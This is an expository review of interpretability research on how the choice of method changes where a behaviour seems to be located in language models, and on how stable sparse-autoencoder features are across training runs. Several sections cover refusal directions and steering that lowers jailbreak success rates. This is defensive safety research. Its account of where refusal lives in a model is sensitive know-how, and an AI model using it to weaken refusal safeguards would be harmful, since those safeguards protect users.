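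In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a newer Qwen model depends on its weakly active neurons. On each pass through the network, they zeroed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's selected experts (sets of MLP neurons that it switches on as needed). The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the fixed vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. These results undermine the view that neurons are too entangled to interpret. But making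 a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a behaviour can be widely distributed even when individual neurons are interpretable.

Defenders of the third view can accept nearly all of this and reply that studying neurons spares researchers only one choice. Neurons exist only in the MLPs, so anyone who studies them has already chosen where in the model to look.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a neuron's job. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. This neuron mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but does one thing if judged by its output. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a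 single thing.

The choice of score can matter just as much. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Computation in the larger models therefore looks more concentrated by share but more spread out by number.

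The choice of baseline can change which layer seems to matter more. Suppose neuron A, in layer 10, has an activation of 5 on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, while neuron B, in layer 20, has activations of 3 and 0. Each unit of activation adds 1 to the refusal score. On a harmful request, setting each neuron to zero lowers the score by 5 for A and 3 for B, so layer 10 seems to matter more. Setting each neuron to its value on harmless requests instead lowers the score by 1 for A and 3 for B, so layer 20 seems to matter more. Both measurements are correct, but the first gives each neuron's total contribution, while the second gives only the part that depends on the request being harmful.

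### Why some locations are still wrong

Even if location depends on the method, some locations are better supported than others. Once a researcher has fixed the method, the model determines the answer, and the researcher can get it wrong. Some methods also fail by their own standards. Makou and colleagues tried a faster, gradient-based search called EAP-IG, which chose quite different edges from ACDC. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. The two searches therefore shouldn't be given equal weight.

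A claimed location can pass its causal test and still be wrong. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss a counterexample in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. In rough outline, an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but isn't read by any later component, while the second is read by later components but is normally 0. A prompt with the concept has the activation (1, 0), and a prompt without it has (−1, 0). An experimenter patches along the diagonal direction, copying only that part of the activation from the first prompt into the second. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1), so the coordinate that later components read is now 1.

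The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes and the patch appears to have worked. But the intact model never used this route, so it would be wrong to conclude from the changed output that the model normally computes its answer here.

The third view may also matter little for a particular behaviour. Its defenders should expect changing the method to move the location more than repeating the same method does, and researchers can measure both shifts. If very different methods kept locating refusal in the same layers, localists would be right about refusal for most practical purposes, and naming the method would mainly serve to keep good records.

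## Whether the answer changes with the site where activations are read

The site where activations are read is the easiest part of the method to change. One team may read the residual stream while another reads what each component adds to it, and the two can name different layers without disagreeing about the computation.

Suppose a model has six layers. At the last token of a harmful request, the layers add 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 units of a refusal signal to the residual stream, in that order. On a harmless request they add none. Activations for requests of the same kind also vary along the refusal direction for unrelated reasons, and in this model that noise grows with depth.

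| Layer | Written by this layer | Running sum | Noise in the sum | Sum divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A team that reads the write sites will report layer 3, while one that looks for the strongest signal in the stream will report layers 5 and 6. A probe on the stream does best at layer 3, where the sum is largest relative to the noise, but only because the noise grows across layers. If the noise were 0.1 at every layer, the probe would do best at layers 5 and 6.

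Patching gives a different answer. Copying the stream at the last token from the harmful run into the harmless one restores 0.7 of the signal after layer 3, 0.9 after layer 4, and all of it after layer 5. A team looking for the first layer that restores the whole signal will therefore name layer 5, or layer 3 if it requires only half.

This assumes that layers 4 and 5 compute their contributions from earlier tokens, which the patch doesn't change. If they respond to the signal layer 3 added to the stream, patching after layer 3 restores the full effect, including their 0.3. So two models with identical numbers in the table can give different patching results.

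Some pairs of findings can't both be true, though. If two teams measured the same direction at the same token, and one found that layer 5 writes the most while the other found that the residual stream doesn't change at layer 5, one team would be wrong, unless two components of the layer cancelled each other out.

### Subject-verb agreement at four sites

Arora and colleagues compared sites in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Their four sentence templates include harder cases, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject has the opposite grammatical number.

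They scored each unit, which is one coordinate of the activations at one token, by

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂d/∂v.

Here x is the sentence, x′ is its counterpart, and d is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The average covers ten points on the path from v(x′) to v(x). This attribution method is called integrated gradients. For each template, the team used 300 sentence pairs to choose the highest-scoring units, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs while mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. They used the same model, sentences, measure d, scoring method and selection rule at every site.

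The depth of the top units varied by site, based on the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units at each. In the MLP activations, they were spread fairly evenly over the network. In the MLP outputs, they clustered in the last two layers. In the residual stream, they were more common in the later layers. In the attention outputs, they were scattered, with unusually high scores in a few layers.

The contrast between the two MLP sites is striking because only one matrix, the down-projection, separates them. That matrix is linear, so for a plain gradient score the totals within a layer must match:

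Σⱼ Δhⱼ · ∂d/∂hⱼ = Σₖ Δmₖ · ∂d/∂mₖ.

Here the h's are the layer's MLP activations, the m's are the coordinates of its MLP output, and Δ is the difference between a sentence and its counterpart. A layer's MLP has the same total importance at both sites, but the division of that total among units can differ. This also holds for integrated gradients if all the units of a layer move along the path together.

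That is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose an early layer has a total effect of 1, split evenly between two neurons, and a late layer has a total effect of 3, split evenly among six. All eight neurons then score 0.5, so the top eight include two from the early layer. If the down-projection spreads each layer's effect evenly over 100 output coordinates, each coordinate scores 0.01 in the early layer and 0.03 in the late one, so the top 100 coordinates all come from the late layer. Adding up the scores within each layer of Llama would show how much of the real contrast arises in this way. Until someone does that, the cluster in the last two layers is poor evidence that the MLPs there account for most of the effect.

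The site also changes how large a circuit seems to be. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations are about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that work equally well. Arora and colleagues found a similar ratio in Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that the difference in size arises because individual coordinates are meaningful before the down-projection but not after it.

Part of the difference between sites, however, comes from the scoring method. The team also tried RelP, which takes one gradient through a copy of the model whose attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are frozen at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. RelP also improved the circuits made of MLP outputs and of residual-stream coordinates. The depth pattern comes from one model, one grammatical task and one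 scoring method, integrated gradients. The tests on Gemma models covered the size of circuits but not their depth.

The even spread in the MLP activations also hides some structure. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and they track whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, the strongest neurons are in layers 29 to 31 and track the verb's number. A chart that sums activations over all tokens merges these two stages into one broad band. Localists could fairly describe the stages as two steps in different locations. Defenders of the distributed view could reply that each step still involves neurons in many layers.

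### Where to estimate a refusal direction

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, separate the choice of where to estimate a direction from the choice of where to add it, which most steering studies make together. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which uses a recurrent update instead of attention. Each layer has a single part, the mixer, whose output goes into the residual stream. They also study transformers, where they mostly add the direction to the attention output.

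At each site, they take the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction and scale it to length 1. When a detector flags a request, they add a multiple of this direction at several layers throughout the answer. They then measure how often jailbreak attempts still succeed. Without the intervention, one standard jailbreak succeeds 98% of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and the transformer Mistral 7B.

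The key experiment used a push of constant absolute length and 100 attempts per condition. Pushing at the write site along a direction estimated there reduced the attack success rate to 6% in Falcon-Mamba and 15% in Mistral. Adding the same direction to the residual stream instead gave 6% and 23%. With a direction estimated in the residual stream, the recorded rate in Falcon-Mamba was 100%, but the model's answers had broken down into repetitive text, which the automatic judge counted as successful attacks.

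Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that where one estimates the direction matters but where one adds it does not. The Falcon-Mamba result can't support the second claim, because the model's architecture guarantees that result. Each layer adds only its mixer output to the stream, so adding a vector to either gives exactly the same sum.

In Mistral the two operations differ, because the layer's MLP takes the stream as input after the attention output has been added. The results there, 15% and 23%, are compatible with no difference, but also with a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. At other strengths, the two sites sometimes gave clearly different results, in either direction. A safer claim is that the place of intervention made little difference in Mistral at the chosen strength.

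### Why the estimate could depend on the site

The residual-stream equation may explain why the two estimates behave so differently. Averages add up as activations do, so a direction estimated in the stream includes every earlier difference between the two sets of requests, such as differences in topic or tone, even those unrelated to refusing.

Suppose a layer writes a difference of 0.6 along the refusal direction and 0.2 along an unrelated one, while the residual stream has accumulated differences of 0.7 and 2.1. A push of length 4 along the write-site estimate adds about 3.8 units of refusal and 1.3 units of the unrelated content, and the same push along the residual estimate reverses those amounts. Getting as much refusal from the residual estimate would take a push three times as long, which could easily garble the text. This explanation is plausible but needs testing, for instance by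 removing the earlier layers' contributions from the residual estimate and trying it again.

It also predicts that the residual estimate should work a little at low strength, and in Llama 3.1 8B it does. Adding the residual estimate to the stream at 5% of the stream's usual length cut successful jailbreaks from 11 to 3 out of 40 attempts, and all the answers stayed coherent. Adding the attention-output estimate to the stream left at least 8 successes at every strength that kept all the answers coherent. Forty attempts are too few to show which estimate is better, but they do show that the residual estimate has some use. Arditi and colleagues also took their refusal direction from the residual stream, and it worked.

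Bosco and Srinivasan report that a direction estimated from the residual stream can control refusal over a narrow range of strengths, so the claim that it doesn't control refusal is too strong. Above that range the text breaks down. In the models where both this estimate and the write-site estimate work, the write-site estimate works over a wider range.

Researchers who compare sites also have to decide what counts as equal strength. In Mistral, vectors in the residual stream are about 28 times as long as those in the attention output, so scaling each push to the usual length at its site makes the push about 28 times larger in the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan scaled their pushes this way in Falcon-Mamba, where the ratio is about 8. Even the smallest push in that test garbled the output when applied to the stream, so the stream seemed to have no usable strength. The test with equal absolute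 lengths showed that the scaling caused this difference between sites.

One result doesn't fit the claim that the place of intervention is irrelevant. In RWKV-6, another recurrent model, a push at one of the write sites reduced jailbreak success from 47.5% to 17.5%. Pushing the residual stream along a direction from the same site had no effect, even though the push was about 19 times as long. Pushing along the stream's own direction also had no effect, even at four times the stream's usual length. Most models would produce nonsense under such a push, so it may not have been applied correctly. If it was, the place of intervention matters a great deal in this model.

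The write site does not have to be in attention. Directions from the MLP outputs reduced jailbreak success from 100% to 0% in Mistral and from 27.5% to 2.5% in Llama, again in tests with 40 attempts. All the main results also come from answers of at most 64 tokens. In Falcon-Mamba answers of up to 256 tokens, no tested intervention strength both blocked the jailbreak and kept the text coherent.

### Readable at both sites

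A probe would not have revealed the difference between the two estimates, because harmfulness is easy to read at both kinds of site. A probe on Falcon-Mamba's mixer output ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 99% of the time, even when the two match in wording and structure. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B does so essentially every time. These are different models, so the figures don't show which site is easier to read.

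A site within a model can also carry information about a behaviour without controlling it. Falcon-Mamba's mixer computes a step size, which governs how much each token changes the model's internal memory. A probe on the step size gets 95% of the matched comparisons right, but fixing the step size at a constant value doesn't change whether the model refuses, so refusal doesn't seem to depend on that information.

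In Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, adding the refusal direction at the state-space write site reduced jailbreak success from 31.7% to 5%. But a probe at the same site couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in jailbreak wording, and flagged all 100 of the harmless ones as harmful even after training on similar examples. Choosing sites by probe accuracy could therefore rule out a site that offers good control over refusal.

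### A stream that its latest outputs don't explain

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, compares sites by tracking the language of a passage. The prompt contains a passage and a table that assigns symbols to four languages, and the model must give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaces activations at the end of the prompt with those from a run with a passage in another language. If this transfers only the language, the model should look up the new language in the original prompt's table.

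The measured effect is the share of trials with the predicted answer, minus the average share across the other wrong answers. In Gemma 4 31B, copying the residual stream at layer 37 gives an effect of 0.17. Copying only that layer's attention output, or only its MLP output, gives 0.02. Neither of these smaller effects is distinguishable from zero in 150 trials.

The sum explains this easily, because the stream at layer 37 contains more than 70 component outputs, of which layer 37 contributed two.

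Mazaheri also repeated the residual-stream experiment with different pairings of passages and got effects of 0.11 and 0.14. Changing the site therefore changed the result much more than repeating the measurement did. People who think the location found depends on the method would expect this, but here the equation is enough to explain the difference.

Another comparison, in Qwen3.6-27B, is harder to explain. Copying the stream after layer 42 gives an effect of 0.425. The stream there is the sum of two parts:

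r(42) = r(35) + the fourteen outputs of layers 36 to 42.

Copying all fourteen outputs together has an effect of only 0.025. The earlier part, r(35), also has little effect by itself, since copying the stream has no detectable effect at layer 33 and an effect of only 0.11 at layer 36. The effect is large only when both parts are copied together.

This could happen if the model switches to the new answer only when the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two parts that contribute 0.4 each would fail separately and succeed together. Mazaheri suggests two other reasons. Replacing many outputs at once may create a combination that the model never produces naturally, and after an early patch, later layers may read the original passage again and restore its language. Masking the passage after the patch would test the second. For now, the sum doesn't explain the result,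 and neither a claim about the early stream nor one about the later outputs describes where the answer comes from.

### The score can look like the site

The choice of score can also create or hide a difference between sites. Mazaheri measures how strongly the name of the new language shows up after a patch, using a lens, a tool that translates activations into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. At layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, copying the attention output seems to have about the same effect as copying the whole stream when the score is the word's percentile rank (0.0135 against 0.0137). On a logarithmic scale of rank, it has 85% of the effect.

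The percentile barely changes when a rank improves near the top. In a vocabulary of about 248,000 entries, moving from 25th place to first changes it by only 0.0001. Without any patching, the effect of needing the language also peaks at different depths under the two scores, layer 26 for the percentile and layer 41 for the logarithm. Both scores use the same activations from the same site, so the 15-layer gap comes entirely from the choice of score.

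Even on the logarithmic scale, copying from different sites can shift the lens reading by similar amounts but have very different effects on behaviour. Copying the stream, the attention output or one attention head at layer 39 shifts the lens reading by between 1.6 and 1.8. Copying the stream shifts the model's preference for the predicted answer by 2.56, but copying either of the other two shifts it by at most 0.44.

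### Temporal preference

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied preferences between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later at several sites in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Probes distinguishing short-term from long-term choices were most accurate at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. Activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts had the largest effect on the attention of layer 24, followed by the MLPs of layers 35 and 31 and the attention of layer 21.

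These locations fit well with a sequence in which attention in layers 21 and 24 brings in the relevant information, a probe can read it most easily soon afterwards, and the late MLPs turn it into a choice. But the order alone doesn't show that one stage feeds the next.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues emphasize that their methods converge on layers 17 to 35. That range covers more than half the network, so agreement on it is weak evidence for a precise location. The agreement on layer 24 is stronger evidence, because patching and two attribution analyses, using different kinds of prompts, all identify that layer's attention.

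The readable region isn't specific to temporal preference either. The team could also read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from layers 19 to 31 with more than 95% accuracy. The result also depends on which token is read. At layer 31, activations for short-term and long-term choices overlap heavily at the marker that ends the user's turn, but they separate cleanly three tokens later, just before the model answers. Someone who read activations only at the marker could easily miss the signal.

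### Which differences are real conflicts

The residual-stream equation can reconcile findings at two locations only if the measurements concern the same direction, token and inputs. It can then explain how layer 3 can write a direction that peaks in the stream at layer 5, or why patching the stream can succeed at a layer whose own outputs have no effect. It also explains the identical results at Falcon-Mamba's two sites, and it could explain much of the difference between the two MLP sites in Llama.

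Many disagreements about refusal don't meet the conditions. For example, Zhao and colleagues located a signal of harmfulness, while Weng and colleagues located where the model writes refusal words, and we can't infer anything about one from the running sum of the other. The two locations are compatible, but we can't conclude from the equation that they belong to one process.

It can't explain two results, the RWKV-6 push and the fourteen outputs in Qwen. The first may be due to a technical fault. The second is better evidence that a behaviour can depend on a combination not found in any single site or run of outputs, although it comes from only 60 trials and a measure that doesn't detect small changes in preference.

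A team could settle much of the uncertainty about where a model computes refusal by fixing one direction in the residual stream and recording, at every token, how much each component writes along it and the running sum. The writes must add up exactly to the stream's value along that direction, so any mismatch would reveal a measurement error. If two teams used the same direction and still named different layers, they would be disagreeing about which measurement should define the location. If they used different directions, they would first have to show that both represent refusal.

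## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

Many teams would take such a direction from a dictionary, because a dictionary offers thousands of directions that researchers can label. This only helps if another dictionary would supply the same direction. Otherwise, two teams could disagree about a location just because they downloaded different dictionaries.

### Two seeds at one site

The mildest change is to retrain a dictionary with a new random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order. Feature order is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across the two dictionaries so that average similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder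 directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Separately trained dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Training more dictionaries is a slow way to find matches for the remaining features. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

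Many of these orphan features look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that label predicts its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on small groups of characters inside longer words. So a convincing label is no evidence that a second training run would find the same feature.

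Agreement also depended on how the dictionaries were set up and trained. It was lower for dictionaries that were wider or allowed more features to be active at once, and higher after longer training. TopK dictionaries agreed less than ones trained with the older penalty on total activity. Agreement was fairly steady across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one, so a claim that rests on a single feature is least reliable there.

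Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what becomes of a feature that doesn't recur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and scored each feature i in one of them by

pᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a feature of similarity ≥ 0.7) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The team called features stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly tracked surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four unstable features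 for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

An unstable feature needn't be noise, though. Take a plane in activation space that one dictionary describes with a horizontal and a vertical axis, and another with the same two axes turned by 45 degrees. No direction in the first dictionary has a similarity above cos 45° ≈ 0.71 with any direction in the second, yet the plane is the same. In four dimensions, one can turn the axes so that the best similarity is only 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would then find nothing in common between two dictionaries that cover exactly the same space. (The coefficients of a sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so a real dictionary would need features pointing both ways along each axis.)

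An activation of length 1 along the horizontal axis switches on one feature at strength 1 in the first dictionary and two features at strength 0.71 in the second. Dictionaries trained from different seeds should agree if activations cluster along particular directions, because the sparsity rule favours those directions. If activations are spread evenly over the plane, the rule favours no pair of axes over another, and the axes a dictionary learns depend on its random start.

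In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the residual stream's, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The unstable features occupy largely the same region from one seed to the next, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another. So a claim that layer 7 represents some property can hold under a new seed even if a claim about a particular feature in that layer doesn't.

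Training the dictionaries with a new seed can still change the reported location. Suppose a researcher searches one dictionary per layer for a feature that fires on French text, and names the first layer that has one. The direction for French may be in the residual stream from layer 6 onwards, but if the layer-6 dictionary splits it between two features that also respond to other things, the researcher will name layer 7. Another seed might have given layer 6. A probe trained separately at each layer would avoid this problem.

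### Crowded features recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with many close neighbours were more reproducible across training runs. They had expected the opposite, because if free rotation were the only factor, another run could learn any of the nearby directions. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia 70M with three seeds and measured each feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Ranking features by this average put a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often a feature fires.

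This agreement could be an artefact, because in a crowded region some feature in the other dictionary will always be close enough to count as a match. Lim and colleagues therefore checked when the features fire. The activity of a stable feature had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match, and 0.03 or less with that of its second-best match. They take this as evidence against a shared subspace as the explanation for their result.

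The check is good evidence that stable features recur, but it covers only features that had a match, and Gerasimov and colleagues use rotation to explain the ones that didn't. Both teams could be right, because the model may have some regions with many distinct, closely packed directions that turn up in every run, and other regions where no direction stands out.

Stability also depended heavily on how the dictionaries were trained. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of the features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Excluding features that never fire raises the last figure to about 16%. Training length mattered about as much. Among features that recurred either in all the other seeds or in none of them, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Every seed also used the same order of training text, which probably increased agreement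 between the dictionaries.

Two features can have the same direction and still affect the model's output differently, because each fires according to its own encoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests for this by ablating both features in a matched pair. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. If language models show the same trend, feature-level claims about them would be easier to reproduce in some layers than in others.

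### Three families and one kind of feature

Switching to another family of dictionaries changes several parts of the training recipe at once. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared three families, with 3.9 million features in six models. They used the simplest features they could find, single-token features, which fire on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Researchers can match these features across two dictionaries by word, without arguing over whether two labels mean the same thing.

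For the causal tests, they picked features whose decoder vector resembles the embedding of one token much more than any other. Wherever such a feature was active, they removed its contribution from the residual stream,

a′ = a − fᵢdᵢ,

where a is the activation, fᵢ the feature's coefficient and dᵢ its decoder vector. They then measured the change in the model's final logit for that token. As a control, they did the same with other features of similar strength. Counting each layer once for every dictionary family tested on it, single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

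A further test checks whether the ablation changes the token's reading at any later layer. Another checks whether the token's rank at the same layer stays within about twice its original value. If the rank stays in that range, other features presumably supply the same information, and Cho and colleagues call the feature locally redundant.

| Model | Family | Layers where removal lowers the logit | Layers where removal affects a later layer | Features whose token keeps its rank |
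|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

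Cho and colleagues say that, on the same base model, Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features are necessary while Llama Scope features are locally redundant. But they tested Llama Scope only on the two models at the bottom of the table, and they didn't test either of the other dictionary families on those models. The difference could come from the models just as easily as from the dictionaries.

I would also be wary of the word "redundant" for Llama.

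Removing a Llama Scope feature in Llama 3.1 8B lowers the token's final logit by a median of 0.37, the largest of the seven medians, compared with 0.0055 in Gemma 2 9B. Logits in different models aren't on a common scale, but features with that much effect do contribute to the model's output. The rank test is also coarse, since a token with a wide lead can lose most of it and still rank first.

Only the Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B rows allow a fair comparison between dictionary families. In Gemma 2 2B the two families give nearly the same result on all three tests. In Gemma 3 1B they differ on which layers show a drop in the logit after removal. With BatchTopK, the logit drops in layers 4, 5, 6 and 8 and in every layer from 11 to 24. With Gemma Scope, it drops in layers 5, 6, 14, 16, 17, 18, 21, 23 and 24. A researcher using BatchTopK would therefore describe a continuous band over the second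 half of the network, while one using Gemma Scope would describe scattered layers.

All nine layers found with Gemma Scope are among the eighteen found with BatchTopK. In the last quarter of the network, the average effect is about five times smaller with Gemma Scope (0.043 against 0.229). Most likely, the effect is in the same layers for both families of dictionaries, but was too weak to detect with Gemma Scope in the other nine.

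In Gemma 2 2B, the largest effects are in late layers with both dictionary families. The two appear to disagree when layers are ranked by statistical significance, because the top layer is 25 with Gemma Scope and 9 with BatchTopK. However, a larger sample makes an effect of the same size more significant, and the BatchTopK dictionary has 318 single-token features at layer 9 and at most 166 in any layer from 14 on.

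In both families, ablating an early layer also causes more total disruption to later layers, partly because more layers come after it.

The method used to detect features can also affect which layers they appear to be in. In GPT-2, 91% of the single-token features are in the first layer, while in Gemma 2 2B they are spread over many layers. But the Gemma counts come from a rule that accepts at most the top 1% of features in each layer, so no layer could have stood out as GPT-2's first layer did.

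### Why the families differ

To look for the cause, Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features, matched by word and layer, in the two smaller Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for its Gemma Scope counterpart. This might be because BatchTopK makes features compete for a limited number of active slots, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold.

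To isolate the effect of the activation function, Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal width on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. This time the JumpReLU features mattered more, at 311 places against 200. Because this reversed the earlier result, they conclude that the activation function can't explain the family difference by itself. The remaining possible explanations are the other training choices, including the training text and the width.

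The reversal may depend on the score. Another test on the same layer measured effects in logits instead of ranks, and TopK features had the larger effect at three of four settings. Their effect was 0.152 with 25 features active and 0.036 with 100, while the effect of JumpReLU features was about 0.04 at every setting.

Two JumpReLU dictionaries for that layer, one from Gemma Scope and one from the community, provide better evidence that the recipe matters. They were trained on the same model and have similar widths, yet removing a Gemma Scope feature did much less damage than removing a community one (a median of 0.51 against 2.06 on a logarithmic scale). Cho and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the lengths of the decoder vectors, which Gemma Scope fixes at 1.

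How much the family matters also depends on the word. For code and maths terms in Gemma 2 2B, the two families' counts of how many later layers a feature affects were within two of each other 93% of the time. For function words, this fell to 29%. Cho and colleagues argue that more complex features are unlikely to agree better than single-token ones. This is plausible, but hard to test without first deciding which complex features correspond.

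### Following a feature from layer to layer

Researchers who trace a concept through the network often match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the next layer's dictionary. Using this method, Cho and colleagues find that 87% of the first layer's features in GPT-2, and 83% in Gemma 2 2B, have no close match in the second layer. After a few layers, fewer than 5% of Gemma's features lack a match. But the threshold for a close match here is a similarity of only 0.3, far below the 0.7 used in the seed comparisons.

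Gemma's figures may also be inflated because every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers. Dictionaries that start with the same numbers may end up with more similar features. A fair test would train dictionaries at neighbouring layers from different seeds, then compare their overlap with that of two dictionaries trained from different seeds at the same layer. If only 42% of features recur at the same layer, 42% recurring at the next layer would be as good as anyone could expect.

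A concept can also seem to vanish between layers because the layers' dictionaries divide it into features differently. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that under the usual sparsity penalty, an optimal dictionary can't have separate features for "dog" and "labrador" if the second fires only when the first does. It tends to have one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs. So if the layer-10 dictionary has "dog" and the layer-11 dictionary has only breeds, the model may still represent dogs in general at layer 11.

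Using a single dictionary everywhere avoids the need for matching. Dorrell took a dictionary trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 and applied it unchanged to five other layers, using the same text each time.

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance unexplained | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

The unexplained share roughly doubles one layer away. At layer 10 it exceeds 1, so guessing the average activation would be more accurate.

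The features also behave differently at different layers. At layer 8, one of them fires on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a text and almost never later. At layer 6, it fires on all of those early tokens. If its activity were plotted by layer, much of the drop from layer 6 to layer 8 would come from using the dictionary where it doesn't fit.

### Dictionaries trained on every layer

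In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activations as separate examples. Many features were active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, because the residual stream preserves what components write to it.

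To measure this, they turned each feature's activity on each token into a distribution over layers,

P(layer ℓ | token t, feature j) = hⱼ(t, ℓ) / Σ hⱼ(t, ℓ′),

where hⱼ(t, ℓ) is the activity of feature j on token t at layer ℓ and the sum runs over all layers. If each feature belonged to one layer, its distribution over all tokens would have almost no variance. In Pythia models, the variance was 54% to 88% of what it was for all features pooled together. For a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens.

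This makes it doubtful to speak of "the layer where this feature is", because the layer depends on the token. But the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each token at each layer, so a feature can drop out when others are stronger, even though its direction is still in the residual stream. A feature that fires at only one layer may therefore be present at others.

### Why links between dictionaries break

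The same cutoff causes problems when researchers connect features across layers. They usually do this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature in one layer affects each feature in a later one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how this method goes wrong with TopK dictionaries.

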